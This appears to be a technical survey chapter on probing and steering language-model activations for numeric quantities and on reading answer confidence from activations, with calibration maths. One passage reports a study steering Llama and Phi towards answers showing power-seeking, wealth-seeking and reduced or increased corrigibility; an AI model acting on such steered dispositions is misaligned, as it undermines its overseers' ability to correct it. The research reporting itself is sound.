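When there are too few examples for the Manifold Probe, one can compare a short list of candidate shapes. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) start from the distances between values that a line, a circle or another shape would produce. They look for a linear projection of the activations that reproduces those distances, and score it on held-out points. Calendar dates fitted a circle best when the question was who did something first, but the same dates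 fitted separate clusters best when the question was who was born in a particular season. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, although the researchers had chosen durations with logarithmic spacing.

The scores for different shapes were often so close that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to choose the best fit. Such near-ties are expected if an encoding fills several dimensions. For example, if both $z$ and the sine and cosine of $2\pi z$ can be read from the activations, one projection shows a line and another shows a circle. Both shapes are then correct, and the best-fitting shape on a list is only one view of the encoding.

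## Does the model use the quantity that the probe reads?

A probe may recover a quantity, and even the exact curve that encodes it, from activations that don't affect the model's output. To test whether the model uses the quantity, researchers intervene on its activations during a run without changing the prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle, but a probe on its later layers can read a circle that the model didn't use to calculate its answer. Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model works out "six months after August" by moving six places round a circle. They searched for a few directions that carry the starting month and copied only those parts of the activations from one prompt to another. Copying October into "two months after April", for example, should change the answer to December. At the last token, these swaps worked over 95% of the time just before the feed-forward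 part of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer itself began to work, so the model combines the month and the offset there. Probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had calculated it.

Swaps can also show where a mistake occurred. When the model got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, copying its activation into an addition prompt produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

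### What counts as evidence

For a yes-or-no property, the main test is whether the intervention flips the answer. A graded quantity allows stricter tests. Suppose we have used a probe to find a direction for year of birth, and the model correctly gives 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper.

At a minimum, the answer should get later the further we push the activation along the direction, and earlier the further we push it the other way. A yes-or-no feature for "modern" would fail this test, because it could produce only two answers. A harder test is whether setting the activation to the point for 1950 produces 1950 and not just some later year. Modell aimed for specific years when steering release dates, whereas Zhu and colleagues only tried to raise the answers to sums.

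A large push in any direction can disrupt a model and change its answers, so a push along the probe's direction should have a much larger effect than one of the same length in a random direction. This test is easy to pass, because natural activations hardly vary along most of a model's thousands of dimensions, and changes there may have little effect on its answers. A push of the same length along another meaningful direction is a stricter comparison. The model's answers about other properties should also stay the same. If a push along the birth-year direction also raises the model's estimate of a city's population, the direction probably encodes something more general, such as large numbers.

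A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may hold the same information at another token or layer, and later layers can partly undo a change.

### Moving birth years and populations

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested several models on facts such as years of birth, populations and elevations. They found their directions with partial least squares, a form of regression that looks for directions along which the activations vary together with the target. The first direction is proportional to

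$$\sum_n (y_n - \bar{y})(h_n - \bar{h})$$

where $h_n$ is the activation for a name and $y_n$ is its number. If the labels were yes or no, this would be the difference of class means. Each later direction fits what the earlier ones leave unexplained. Heinzerling and Inui used the model's own answer as $y_n$, so the directions predict what the model says, whether or not it is true.

They fitted the directions on 1,000 well-known people or places per property, then moved the activations of 100 others along one direction at a time, at 80 different strengths. To keep later layers from undoing the change, they edited five neighbouring layers at once and up to four tokens around the name. Llama 2 13B gave these years for Popper's birth, with strength 1 marking the edge of the range found in the training examples:

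| Strength | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 1815 | 1619 | 1887 | 1902 | 1929 | 1932 | 1941 | 1941 |
| Fifth direction | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 |

Both directions have the right sign, but the fifth keeps the years in better order: its Spearman correlation is 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the other. So the direction most closely related to the answer is not always the best one for changing it.

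The rank correlation can be high even when the model's answers are absurd. For the German town of Zittau, the model's answer rose from 40,000 people to 1.3 billion at a strength of 0.2, and to 7.5 billion at 0.5. The correlation was again 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model jumps between numbers it has often seen, since 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion were once the populations of China and the Earth.

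Decoding and steering also gave different rankings of how well the model encodes each property. Elevation was the hardest of six properties to predict from the activations, with an R² of 0.43 compared with at least 0.79 for the others. Yet steering elevation kept the answers in better order (0.88) than steering birth year (0.84), population (0.65) or longitude (0.55). Longitude's low score may be partly due to its wrapping around at 180 degrees.

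The interventions were less successful at leaving other properties alone. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property that the researchers meant to change and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are reasonable, because a person born later should usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui think the smaller model may use one general scale from small to large for many properties, and convert a position on it into a year or a population depending on the question. If so, a probe for birth year would read a quantity that the model uses, but that quantity would not be specific to birth year.

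### Following a curve

Moving along one direction makes most sense if the encoding is straight. Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight paths with the splines they had fitted through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Using the same questions, they replaced the layer-28 activation with each of 50 points in turn along a path from one answer to another, and averaged the results over 16 prompts.

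Along the curve, the probability passed through neighbouring values in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the possible answers.

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of the way round from each other, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 radii from the centre. Its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22 radii, which gives little basis for predicting one day over another. The midpoint of the shorter arc lies on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

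Wurgaft and colleagues scored how natural each path's outputs were. They fitted another curve through the probabilities that the model gives without any intervention, then measured the distance from each steered output $p$ to the closest output $q$ on that curve:

$$d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

The distance is zero if the two outputs are identical. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 from certainty about either day. They accumulated these distances along the path into an energy score, where lower means more natural:

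| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The straight path's score is 2.6 to 3 times as high as the spline's in every task, but the method guarantees part of the spline's advantage. The spline passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it should produce those days in order even if the points between them have no meaning. A zigzag of straight segments through the same averages would probably do the same.

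They also ran the test in reverse, which is more convincing. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the spline. The activations they found were closer to the spline than a straight line was. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 compared with 0.42; for letters, 0.78 compared with 0.23; and for ages, 0.47 compared with 0.24.

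Two further experiments test whether steering can change one property without changing others, and whether it works for a continuous quantity. In the first, the model learned from its prompt that arbitrary words were neighbours on a five-by-five grid. Steering along a fitted surface could move its predictions up and down the grid with little sideways movement, or sideways with little vertical movement. In the second, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the network's curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path blurred the car and then made it jump.

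Sarfati and colleagues steered another continuous quantity, the mean that Llama 3.2 1B infers from a list of random numbers. They moved activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, keeping the target standard deviation at 100. Along a straight path, the predictions became much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, whereas along a curved path the spread stayed closer to 100. Steering along a second curve, built from the probe's weight vectors, also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

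A wide spread can also occur naturally, though. When the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model's own path from 300 to 700 therefore also leaves the curve for a fixed spread. The widening makes sense, because a sudden change in the data is a good reason for a less certain prediction. The right path depends on whether we want to change the mean alone or imitate how the model's predictions shift when the data change.

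### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A curve fitted to the weekdays includes points between Monday and Tuesday, but researchers have measured only the two ends. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the model uses the points in between. They fitted the weekday ring in the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered at layer 2, at the weekday's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

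Equal steps around the ring changed Llama-3.1-8B's output little near each weekday and much more between them. The researchers also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. For changes along the ring, the effect was 3.7 times as large between weekdays as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. The areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each weekday, like the spokes of a wheel.

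Earlier studies found that models tend to be less sensitive around naturally occurring activations, so the pattern suggests seven separate states. It doesn't prove this, because nobody fully understands what causes these areas of low sensitivity. The contrast was also much weaker when the researchers counted changes in all directions, at 1.12 times in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL.

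**Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" move a weekday's activation slightly towards the day before, and phrases for later times move it towards the day after. If the ring encodes time continuously, the gaps between weekdays would represent hours. The researchers wrote sentences with 22 clock times on each weekday and found that 99.8% of the variation among the hours lay outside the weekday plane. The remainder shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

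They then steered the weekday token in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the ring works as a clock, moving halfway along it to the next day should change the predicted time by 12 hours. The move changed it by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same length along the direction from early to late times, with its component along the ring removed, shifted the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. A random direction had almost no effect. The early-to-late comparison makes the negative result convincing because it shows that a change of that size at that token can affect the predicted hour.

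The gaps between days on the ring don't seem to represent doubt about which day it is. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater doubt moved activations inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring. When both days were equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. For days two or three apart, they formed two clusters, one on each day's spoke, so their average would fall in the gap even though hardly any of the activations lie there.

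The researchers also recorded weekday activations in 32,799 excerpts from web pages. At first, these activations seemed to fill the gaps between weekdays on the ring. The researchers then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removed any effect the surrounding text had on all weekdays alike. This left seven clusters with little between them, so context mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it.

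### Why the two weekday studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which layer is steered. After layer 28, Llama has only a few layers left, so blending two activations produces roughly a blend of their outputs. Steering there can look smooth even if the model doesn't use intermediate values. After layer 2, nearly all the layers remain, and they can shift an unusual activation towards a more typical one.

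The prompts differ as well. The seven weekdays together get 74% of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, but only 2% in the sentences about missed trains, at the point where the researchers measured the output. To separate the effects of prompt and site, the researchers repeated their test on the arithmetic questions. The steps appeared when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and disappeared when they steered the answer position at layer 28, so the steps don't depend on the missed-train sentences.

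The two interventions also differ in whether they change the day in the question or the day in the answer. Steering the weekday token succeeded about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering the answer position didn't work until layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found that the model computes the answer. A smooth change in the answer is therefore compatible with a stepped response to the question.

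Weekdays are also an unusually hard test of continuity. At layer 2, the activation at a weekday's token still largely reflects which of seven tokens the model read, and training has probably done little to shape how later layers handle values in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count and the mean of a list of numbers don't come from a single token, so they may behave differently. The researchers make a similar point and suggest testing colour next.

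The result means that smooth steering along a curve fitted through a few known values isn't enough to show that the model uses the whole curve. The risk of mistaking part of the fit for something the model uses grows with the gaps between known values, so it is greater for a curve through the seven weekdays than for one through every year from 1950 to 2020. One way to check is to leave some known values out of the fit, such as age 42 on a curve through ages, then steer to the points the curve predicts for them and see whether the model gives those values.

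### Blended words and shortened tokens

Some evidence for continuity comes from changing the input itself. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave six open models inputs that no text could produce. In one experiment, they replaced a word with a weighted average of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". As the share of banana grew, Llama 3's answer to whether the result was red changed smoothly from yes to no, but it always answered yes when asked whether the result was a fruit.

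A smooth change is not very surprising, because a transformer is built from continuous functions and its probabilities can't truly jump. Even the weekday staircase is continuous at small enough steps. The important question is whether the intermediate answers make sense. When asked for the most common colour of the blended fruit, Llama 3, Mistral and an early Gemma model moved from red through green to yellow. Marro and colleagues interpret this as the models placing another fruit between apples and bananas. But apples and unripe bananas are both often green, so the models may just be naming a colour that the two fruits share.

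Their counting experiment tests a graded quantity more directly. They reduced the weight of some tokens in attention and moved later tokens' positions closer, as though each shortened token took up only part of a position. When the prompt contained the word "apple" four times, Llama 3 answered that there were four fruits. As the researchers shortened those four tokens, the model's most likely answer fell to three, then two, then one.

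A model that counted only whole tokens would always give the same answer. Across 200 such prompts, the models gave 2.9 times as many different answers on average, ranging from 1.85 times for Mistral to 3.6 times for Llama 2. This shows that the count varies with token length and that the models don't simply treat each token as present or absent. But the score measures only how many different numbers became the top answer, not whether they appeared in order or at the right lengths, so it doesn't show that four half-length apples count as two.

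### When a straight line is enough

Whether the curve matters depends partly on how far we steer. On a circle of radius $r$, a straight path between points separated by an angle $\theta$ strays from the arc by at most

$$r\left(1 - \cos\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

A straight line between two points on a circle strays from the circle by at most 3% of the radius if the points are 30 degrees apart, but by up to 78% if they are 154 degrees apart, as Monday and Thursday are. A small change can therefore follow a straight line and stay close to the encoding, even if the encoding is strongly curved. Hindupur and colleagues found that moving along one direction was enough to change Qwen2.5's answer about which of two numbers was larger, although the numbers lay on a curve.

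In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how curvature affects steering on artificial data. They placed two groups of points on a sphere in a 512-dimensional space and moved points from one group towards the other. Their curved method applies principal component analysis to the activations and their products, so a straight step in the resulting components is a curved step in activation space. The straight and curved methods performed about equally on large, gently curved spheres, but on small ones straight steering pushed points far off the surface, especially at high strengths.

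The results on real models were less clear. Raval and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini towards answers that show certain traits, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing such an answer.

| Model and path | Corrigibility | Power-seeking | Self-awareness | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
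| Llama, straight | 21 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Llama, curved | 17 | 47 | 24 | 28 |
| Phi, straight | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Phi, curved | 93.4 | 14.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 |

In open-ended answers, straight steering did better on Llama for three of four traits, most clearly for rudeness (86 points against 26 on a 100-point scale). On Phi, curved steering did better for two traits, tied on one and did worse on one. Curvature alone may not explain Phi's large gap on corrigibility. Straight steering had almost no effect on Phi's answers to any of the multiple-choice questions, but it raised the scores of Phi's open-ended answers by 61 to 85 points or more, so the steering strength or layer may have suited open-ended questions better.

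Raval and colleagues also report that the shortest path between two activations through a learned space is often much longer than the straight line between them, and conclude that the activations are curved. But they measure the straight line in the learned space's compressed coordinates, which have their own scale, so even a flat arrangement could produce this result.

These tests suggest that it is simpler and more useful to check whether curved steering moves activations furthest when they start furthest from their paired example of the trait. On Llama, curved steering beat straight steering for the three traits where the correlation between these distances was clearly positive (0.38 to 0.54). Straight steering did better for four of the other five, where the correlation was weak or negative. Each trait had only two labelled classes, so the tests show which path changes behaviour more,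 but not whether a point halfway along it produces half as much of the trait.

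## Can a model's degree of confidence be read from its activations?

Probes can often estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right, and their estimates are usually better calibrated than the confidence the model states. But researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities, and a probe for each needs its own labels. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers "Sydney" every time and claims to be 95% sure, although the capital is Canberra.

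| Quantity | In the example | Labels for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is correct | 0% | Whether each answer is right, or the share of repeated answers that are right |
| Spread of the model's possible answers | None | How much repeated answers differ in meaning |
| Stated confidence | 95% | The number the model writes |
| Belief about an uncertain quantity in the input | Not involved | The distribution behind the input, or the model's own predictions |

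A common measure of spread groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten identical answers give 0, while seven for Canberra and three for Sydney give 0.61. This label doesn't need an answer key, but answers can vary widely even when the model knows the subject. Asked to name a prime number, for example, it may give a different right answer every time. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, and Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that researchers have trained probes to predict the entropy from a single run.

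Xi and colleagues also cite evidence that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit or withhold an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, cites a finding that the activation directions for stated confidence and for correctness are at right angles. A probe trained on stated confidence numbers could therefore predict those numbers very accurately and still reproduce the model's overconfidence.

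### Training on right and wrong answers

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper distinguished the probability that a particular answer is correct from the probability, estimated before any answer is proposed, that the model will answer a question correctly. For the first, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave. For the second, they added a small output layer and trained it on whether each of 30 sampled answers per question was correct. They also fine-tuned the language model, so this wasn't a probe of a fixed network, but later probes use the same kind of labels.

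The usual design today is a logistic probe on activations recorded before, during or after the answer, with right or wrong as the label. A probability was the wrong reading for temperature, where we wanted an amount. Here the probability is the amount we want. If a share $q$ of the answers with the same activation are right, and the probe gives them probability $p$, the average loss is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

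which is lowest when $p = q$. Labels of 0 and 1 can therefore train a graded output.

The alternative is to sample several answers to each question and train the probe to predict the share that are right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) did this with activations from before the answer, using 50 samples per question for small Qwen models and 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. If a model gets a question right half the time, the standard error of the measured share is 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.22 with 5.

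On competition mathematics, predicted and actual shares had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 for two Qwen models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers allowed the model more reasoning. Predictions from the words of the question alone reached 0.47 for Qwen and 0.25 to 0.42 for GPT-OSS. Probes on the same activations predicted how hard students had found the questions more accurately, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

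Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether the model succeeded, and most reached an AUROC above 0.7. They conclude that success is easier to predict than the share of right answers. But AUROC and Spearman correlation are on different scales, and the datasets differed, so the results don't show which label produces a better probe. More reasoning also weakened the classifiers. For GPT-OSS, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 while accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, perhaps because activations from before the answer can't reflect reasoning that hasn't happened.

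In practice, the share of right answers may rarely fall between none and all. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and for 84.6% of the questions the answers were either all right or all wrong. After training on these shares, the model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. An earlier attempt had failed because Cacioli kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was right. The training data then had almost no examples of low confidence, so the model learned to be confident about everything.

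### Evidence or difficulty?

A probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct just by detecting how hard the question is. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested for something more specific, using pictures whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one task, the model chose which of two patches had higher contrast, and the researchers measured the difference between its scores for the two answers. The model computes those scores with a fixed matrix, so the difference works like a linear probe whose weights come from the model.

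In Qwen 2.5 7B, answers with a larger score difference were still more often right when irrelevant details, such as visual noise, varied but the difficulty stayed fixed. As the pictures got easier, the difference grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones.

A noisy measure of evidence would be larger on easy pictures than on hard ones when the model is right, but smaller when it is wrong. Suppose the total evidence for the right answer is $\Delta$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers wrongly when the total is negative. Raising $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 2 makes the picture easier. The average size of the total then rises from 1.0 to 2.1 when the model is right, but falls from 0.64 to 0.37 when it is wrong, because the noise rarely pushes the total far below zero. Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in four models. In complex visual reasoning, the score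 difference still predicted correctness after accounting for difficulty, but the full pattern disappeared.

### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, we sort $N$ predictions into bins and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

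Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The table works through 100 predictions.

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
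| **Total** | **100** | **41** | | | **0.13** |

This probe has an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.69. A probe that gave every answer a confidence of 0.41 would have a perfect ECE of 0, although it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking. It is 0.238 for the probe in the table and 0.242 for the constant guess, so overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of the probe's ranking. Setting the confidence in each bin to the bin's accuracy would lower the score to 0.214.

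Expected calibration error (ECE) values from different studies aren't strictly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while others use bins of equal width. Small test sets also raise the ECE, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both methods correct a probe's probabilities using labelled examples that the probe hasn't seen. Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset to the probe's log-odds $s$:

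$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, log-odds of 4 become 1.2, which lowers the probability from 98% to 77%.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. It sorts the examples by score, and wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups. Four equal groups with accuracies of 20%, 50%, 40% and 70% become 20%, 45%, 45% and 70%. This can correct distortions that a slope and an offset can't, but it needs more data. It would bring the ECE to zero on the 100 predictions above, but probably not on 100 new ones.

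Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether given answers to medical exam questions were correct. Their logistic probes ranked textbook-style statements fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.775. But the raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.341 averaged over the four models and four writing styles. Platt scaling reduced this error to 0.135, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted.

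The raw scores were probably extreme because the probes had about 800 training statements for thousands of activations, so they could separate the training classes perfectly and push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The corrected scores may be better calibrated than they look, because each test used only about 100 statements in ten bins. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1.

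Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order of the scores, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties, so neither helps much in telling right answers from wrong ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where they used raw and recalibrated confidence scores to choose between a person's answer and a model's. They tested 260 configurations, and the best policy in each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources.

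### Probes against stated confidence

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) probed Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. Given a question and some articles, the model reasons and then gives an answer with a probability. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer was right from activations pooled over many tokens, some with a plain average and some with a weighted one. The design they chose averages products of pairs of projections, which captures how activations vary together. It ranked answers about as well as the weighted average did but was less overconfident.

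On 3,020 answers to test questions, the probe and the model's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time, and when it was 75%, they were right 44% of the time.

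This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of right and wrong answers to similar questions. The probe and the model's stated confidence rank answers equally well, so recalibrating the stated confidence on the same data might have closed most of the gap.

Xi and colleagues tested recalibration on factual questions. They trained a logistic probe on the activation between a model's reasoning and its answer, using 10,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets.

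| Dataset | Share of answers right | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence on that dataset to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. On the other three datasets, the same correction left an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. The probe also ranked answers better, so its advantage doesn't come only from having been calibrated.

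The forecasting study found a similar advantage in two general-purpose models. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence, and an ECE of 0.102, against 0.255. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ECE was 0.054, against 0.287 for stated confidence. The probe also seemed to rank that model's answers better, but this advantage was no longer clear without the cases where the answer had leaked into the reasoning that the probe read.

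A probe's calibration also depends on whether the activations come from before or after the answer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared the two in five open models and found that probes on the later activations were better calibrated through most of the network. Kale then used ridge regression to predict the later probe's probability, a graded label that doesn't require repeated sampling, from the earlier activations. These predictions recovered much of the improvement in calibration before the model had written an answer.

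### Knowing the question but not the answer

The probe in Xi and colleagues' study mostly detects which questions the model can answer. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for the other model they tested, Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

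Researchers can control for this by measuring how reliably the model answers each question correctly. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses the share of correct answers among 20 samples, which has 21 possible values. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little across questions to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still distinguish two answers to the same question.

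Probes also fail on consistent mistakes, such as when a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average probability of 0.67. Measuring the spread of the answers wouldn't help, because they don't vary. In the forecasting study, when a larger version of the forecaster had to answer without reasoning first and got the answer wrong, the right answer was usually missing from its candidates.

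A well-calibrated probe can still miss many errors. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a probe gives every answer a 0.8 probability of being correct, it is perfectly calibrated but never flags a mistake. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solving hard mathematics problems. The probe was calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. But it gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable, and to 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout. A classifier using only features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking, reached an AUROC of 0.77.

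The right-or-wrong label is the same for recoverable and unrecoverable failures. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on how often the model succeeded when it restarted from points within wrong solutions. This probe used the same activations but tended to score unrecoverable solutions lower than recoverable ones, the reverse of the first probe's order. The two probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

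### Training a model to state the probe's confidence

Using a probe requires access to activations, which most commercial services don't provide. Xi and colleagues therefore trained models to output the probe's estimate as text. They sampled 20 answers to each training question, scored them with the probe, and replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score. They then used another model to filter out examples whose wording didn't fit the new number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

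Training Qwen on texts whose confidence numbers were based on a probe's scores reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other datasets. Training on the same texts with their original confidence numbers left the ECE at 0.522 on the other datasets, so the improvement came from the probe's scores. Giving every answer to a question the same average probe score reduced the ECE on those datasets further, to 0.099.

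Training the model on the share of right answers, instead of the probe's scores, gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.227 on the other datasets, although those shares estimated accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the model's activations. The shares also include variation that the activations don't encode, which the model can only memorise question by question. The model trained on the probe's scores still can't detect consistent mistakes, because the probe can't either.

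### Does the scale transfer between tasks?

A probe's ranking often transfers to a new task better than its probabilities do. A probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA could still rank answers to mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer reliable. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same when they trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic, code and story completion.

One reason is that accuracy differs between tasks. Suppose a probe is calibrated on a task where 73% of answers are right, then moved to one where only 7% are. If the activations are distributed as before among right answers and among wrong ones, the probe's log-odds are now about 3.6 too high, and a reading of 50% should be about 3%. Xi and colleagues' probe did much better than that on SimpleQA, so the activations must reflect much of the drop in accuracy. When they don't, refitting the offset $b$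 on some labelled examples from the new task should help.

Sometimes the ranking fails as well. When Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on new medical specialties, AUROC fell by only 0.03, and rewriting the questions in another style lowered it by about 0.10. Moving to two other collections of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. Putting questions from the harder collection into the original format made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how that collection's wrong answers were written.

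The forecasting team trained probes on one set of math problems and tested them on competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative that didn't use activations. The team had also trained a version of the model to state calibrated confidence. For that version, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked answers better.

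### Beliefs about a number in the input

A model can also be uncertain about a quantity it has to infer from the prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B random numbers whose mean and standard deviation it had to infer. The model's activations trace a curve for each quantity, and the two curves are roughly at right angles. Other Llama models and two other model families produced similar curves. Because the activations follow a curve, a linear probe for the model's estimate of the standard deviation may compress parts of the scale, as it would on a half circle.

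The standard deviation here measures how much the numbers vary, not how uncertain their mean is. After seeing 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, a statistician would know the mean to within about 10 but could predict the next number only to within about 100.

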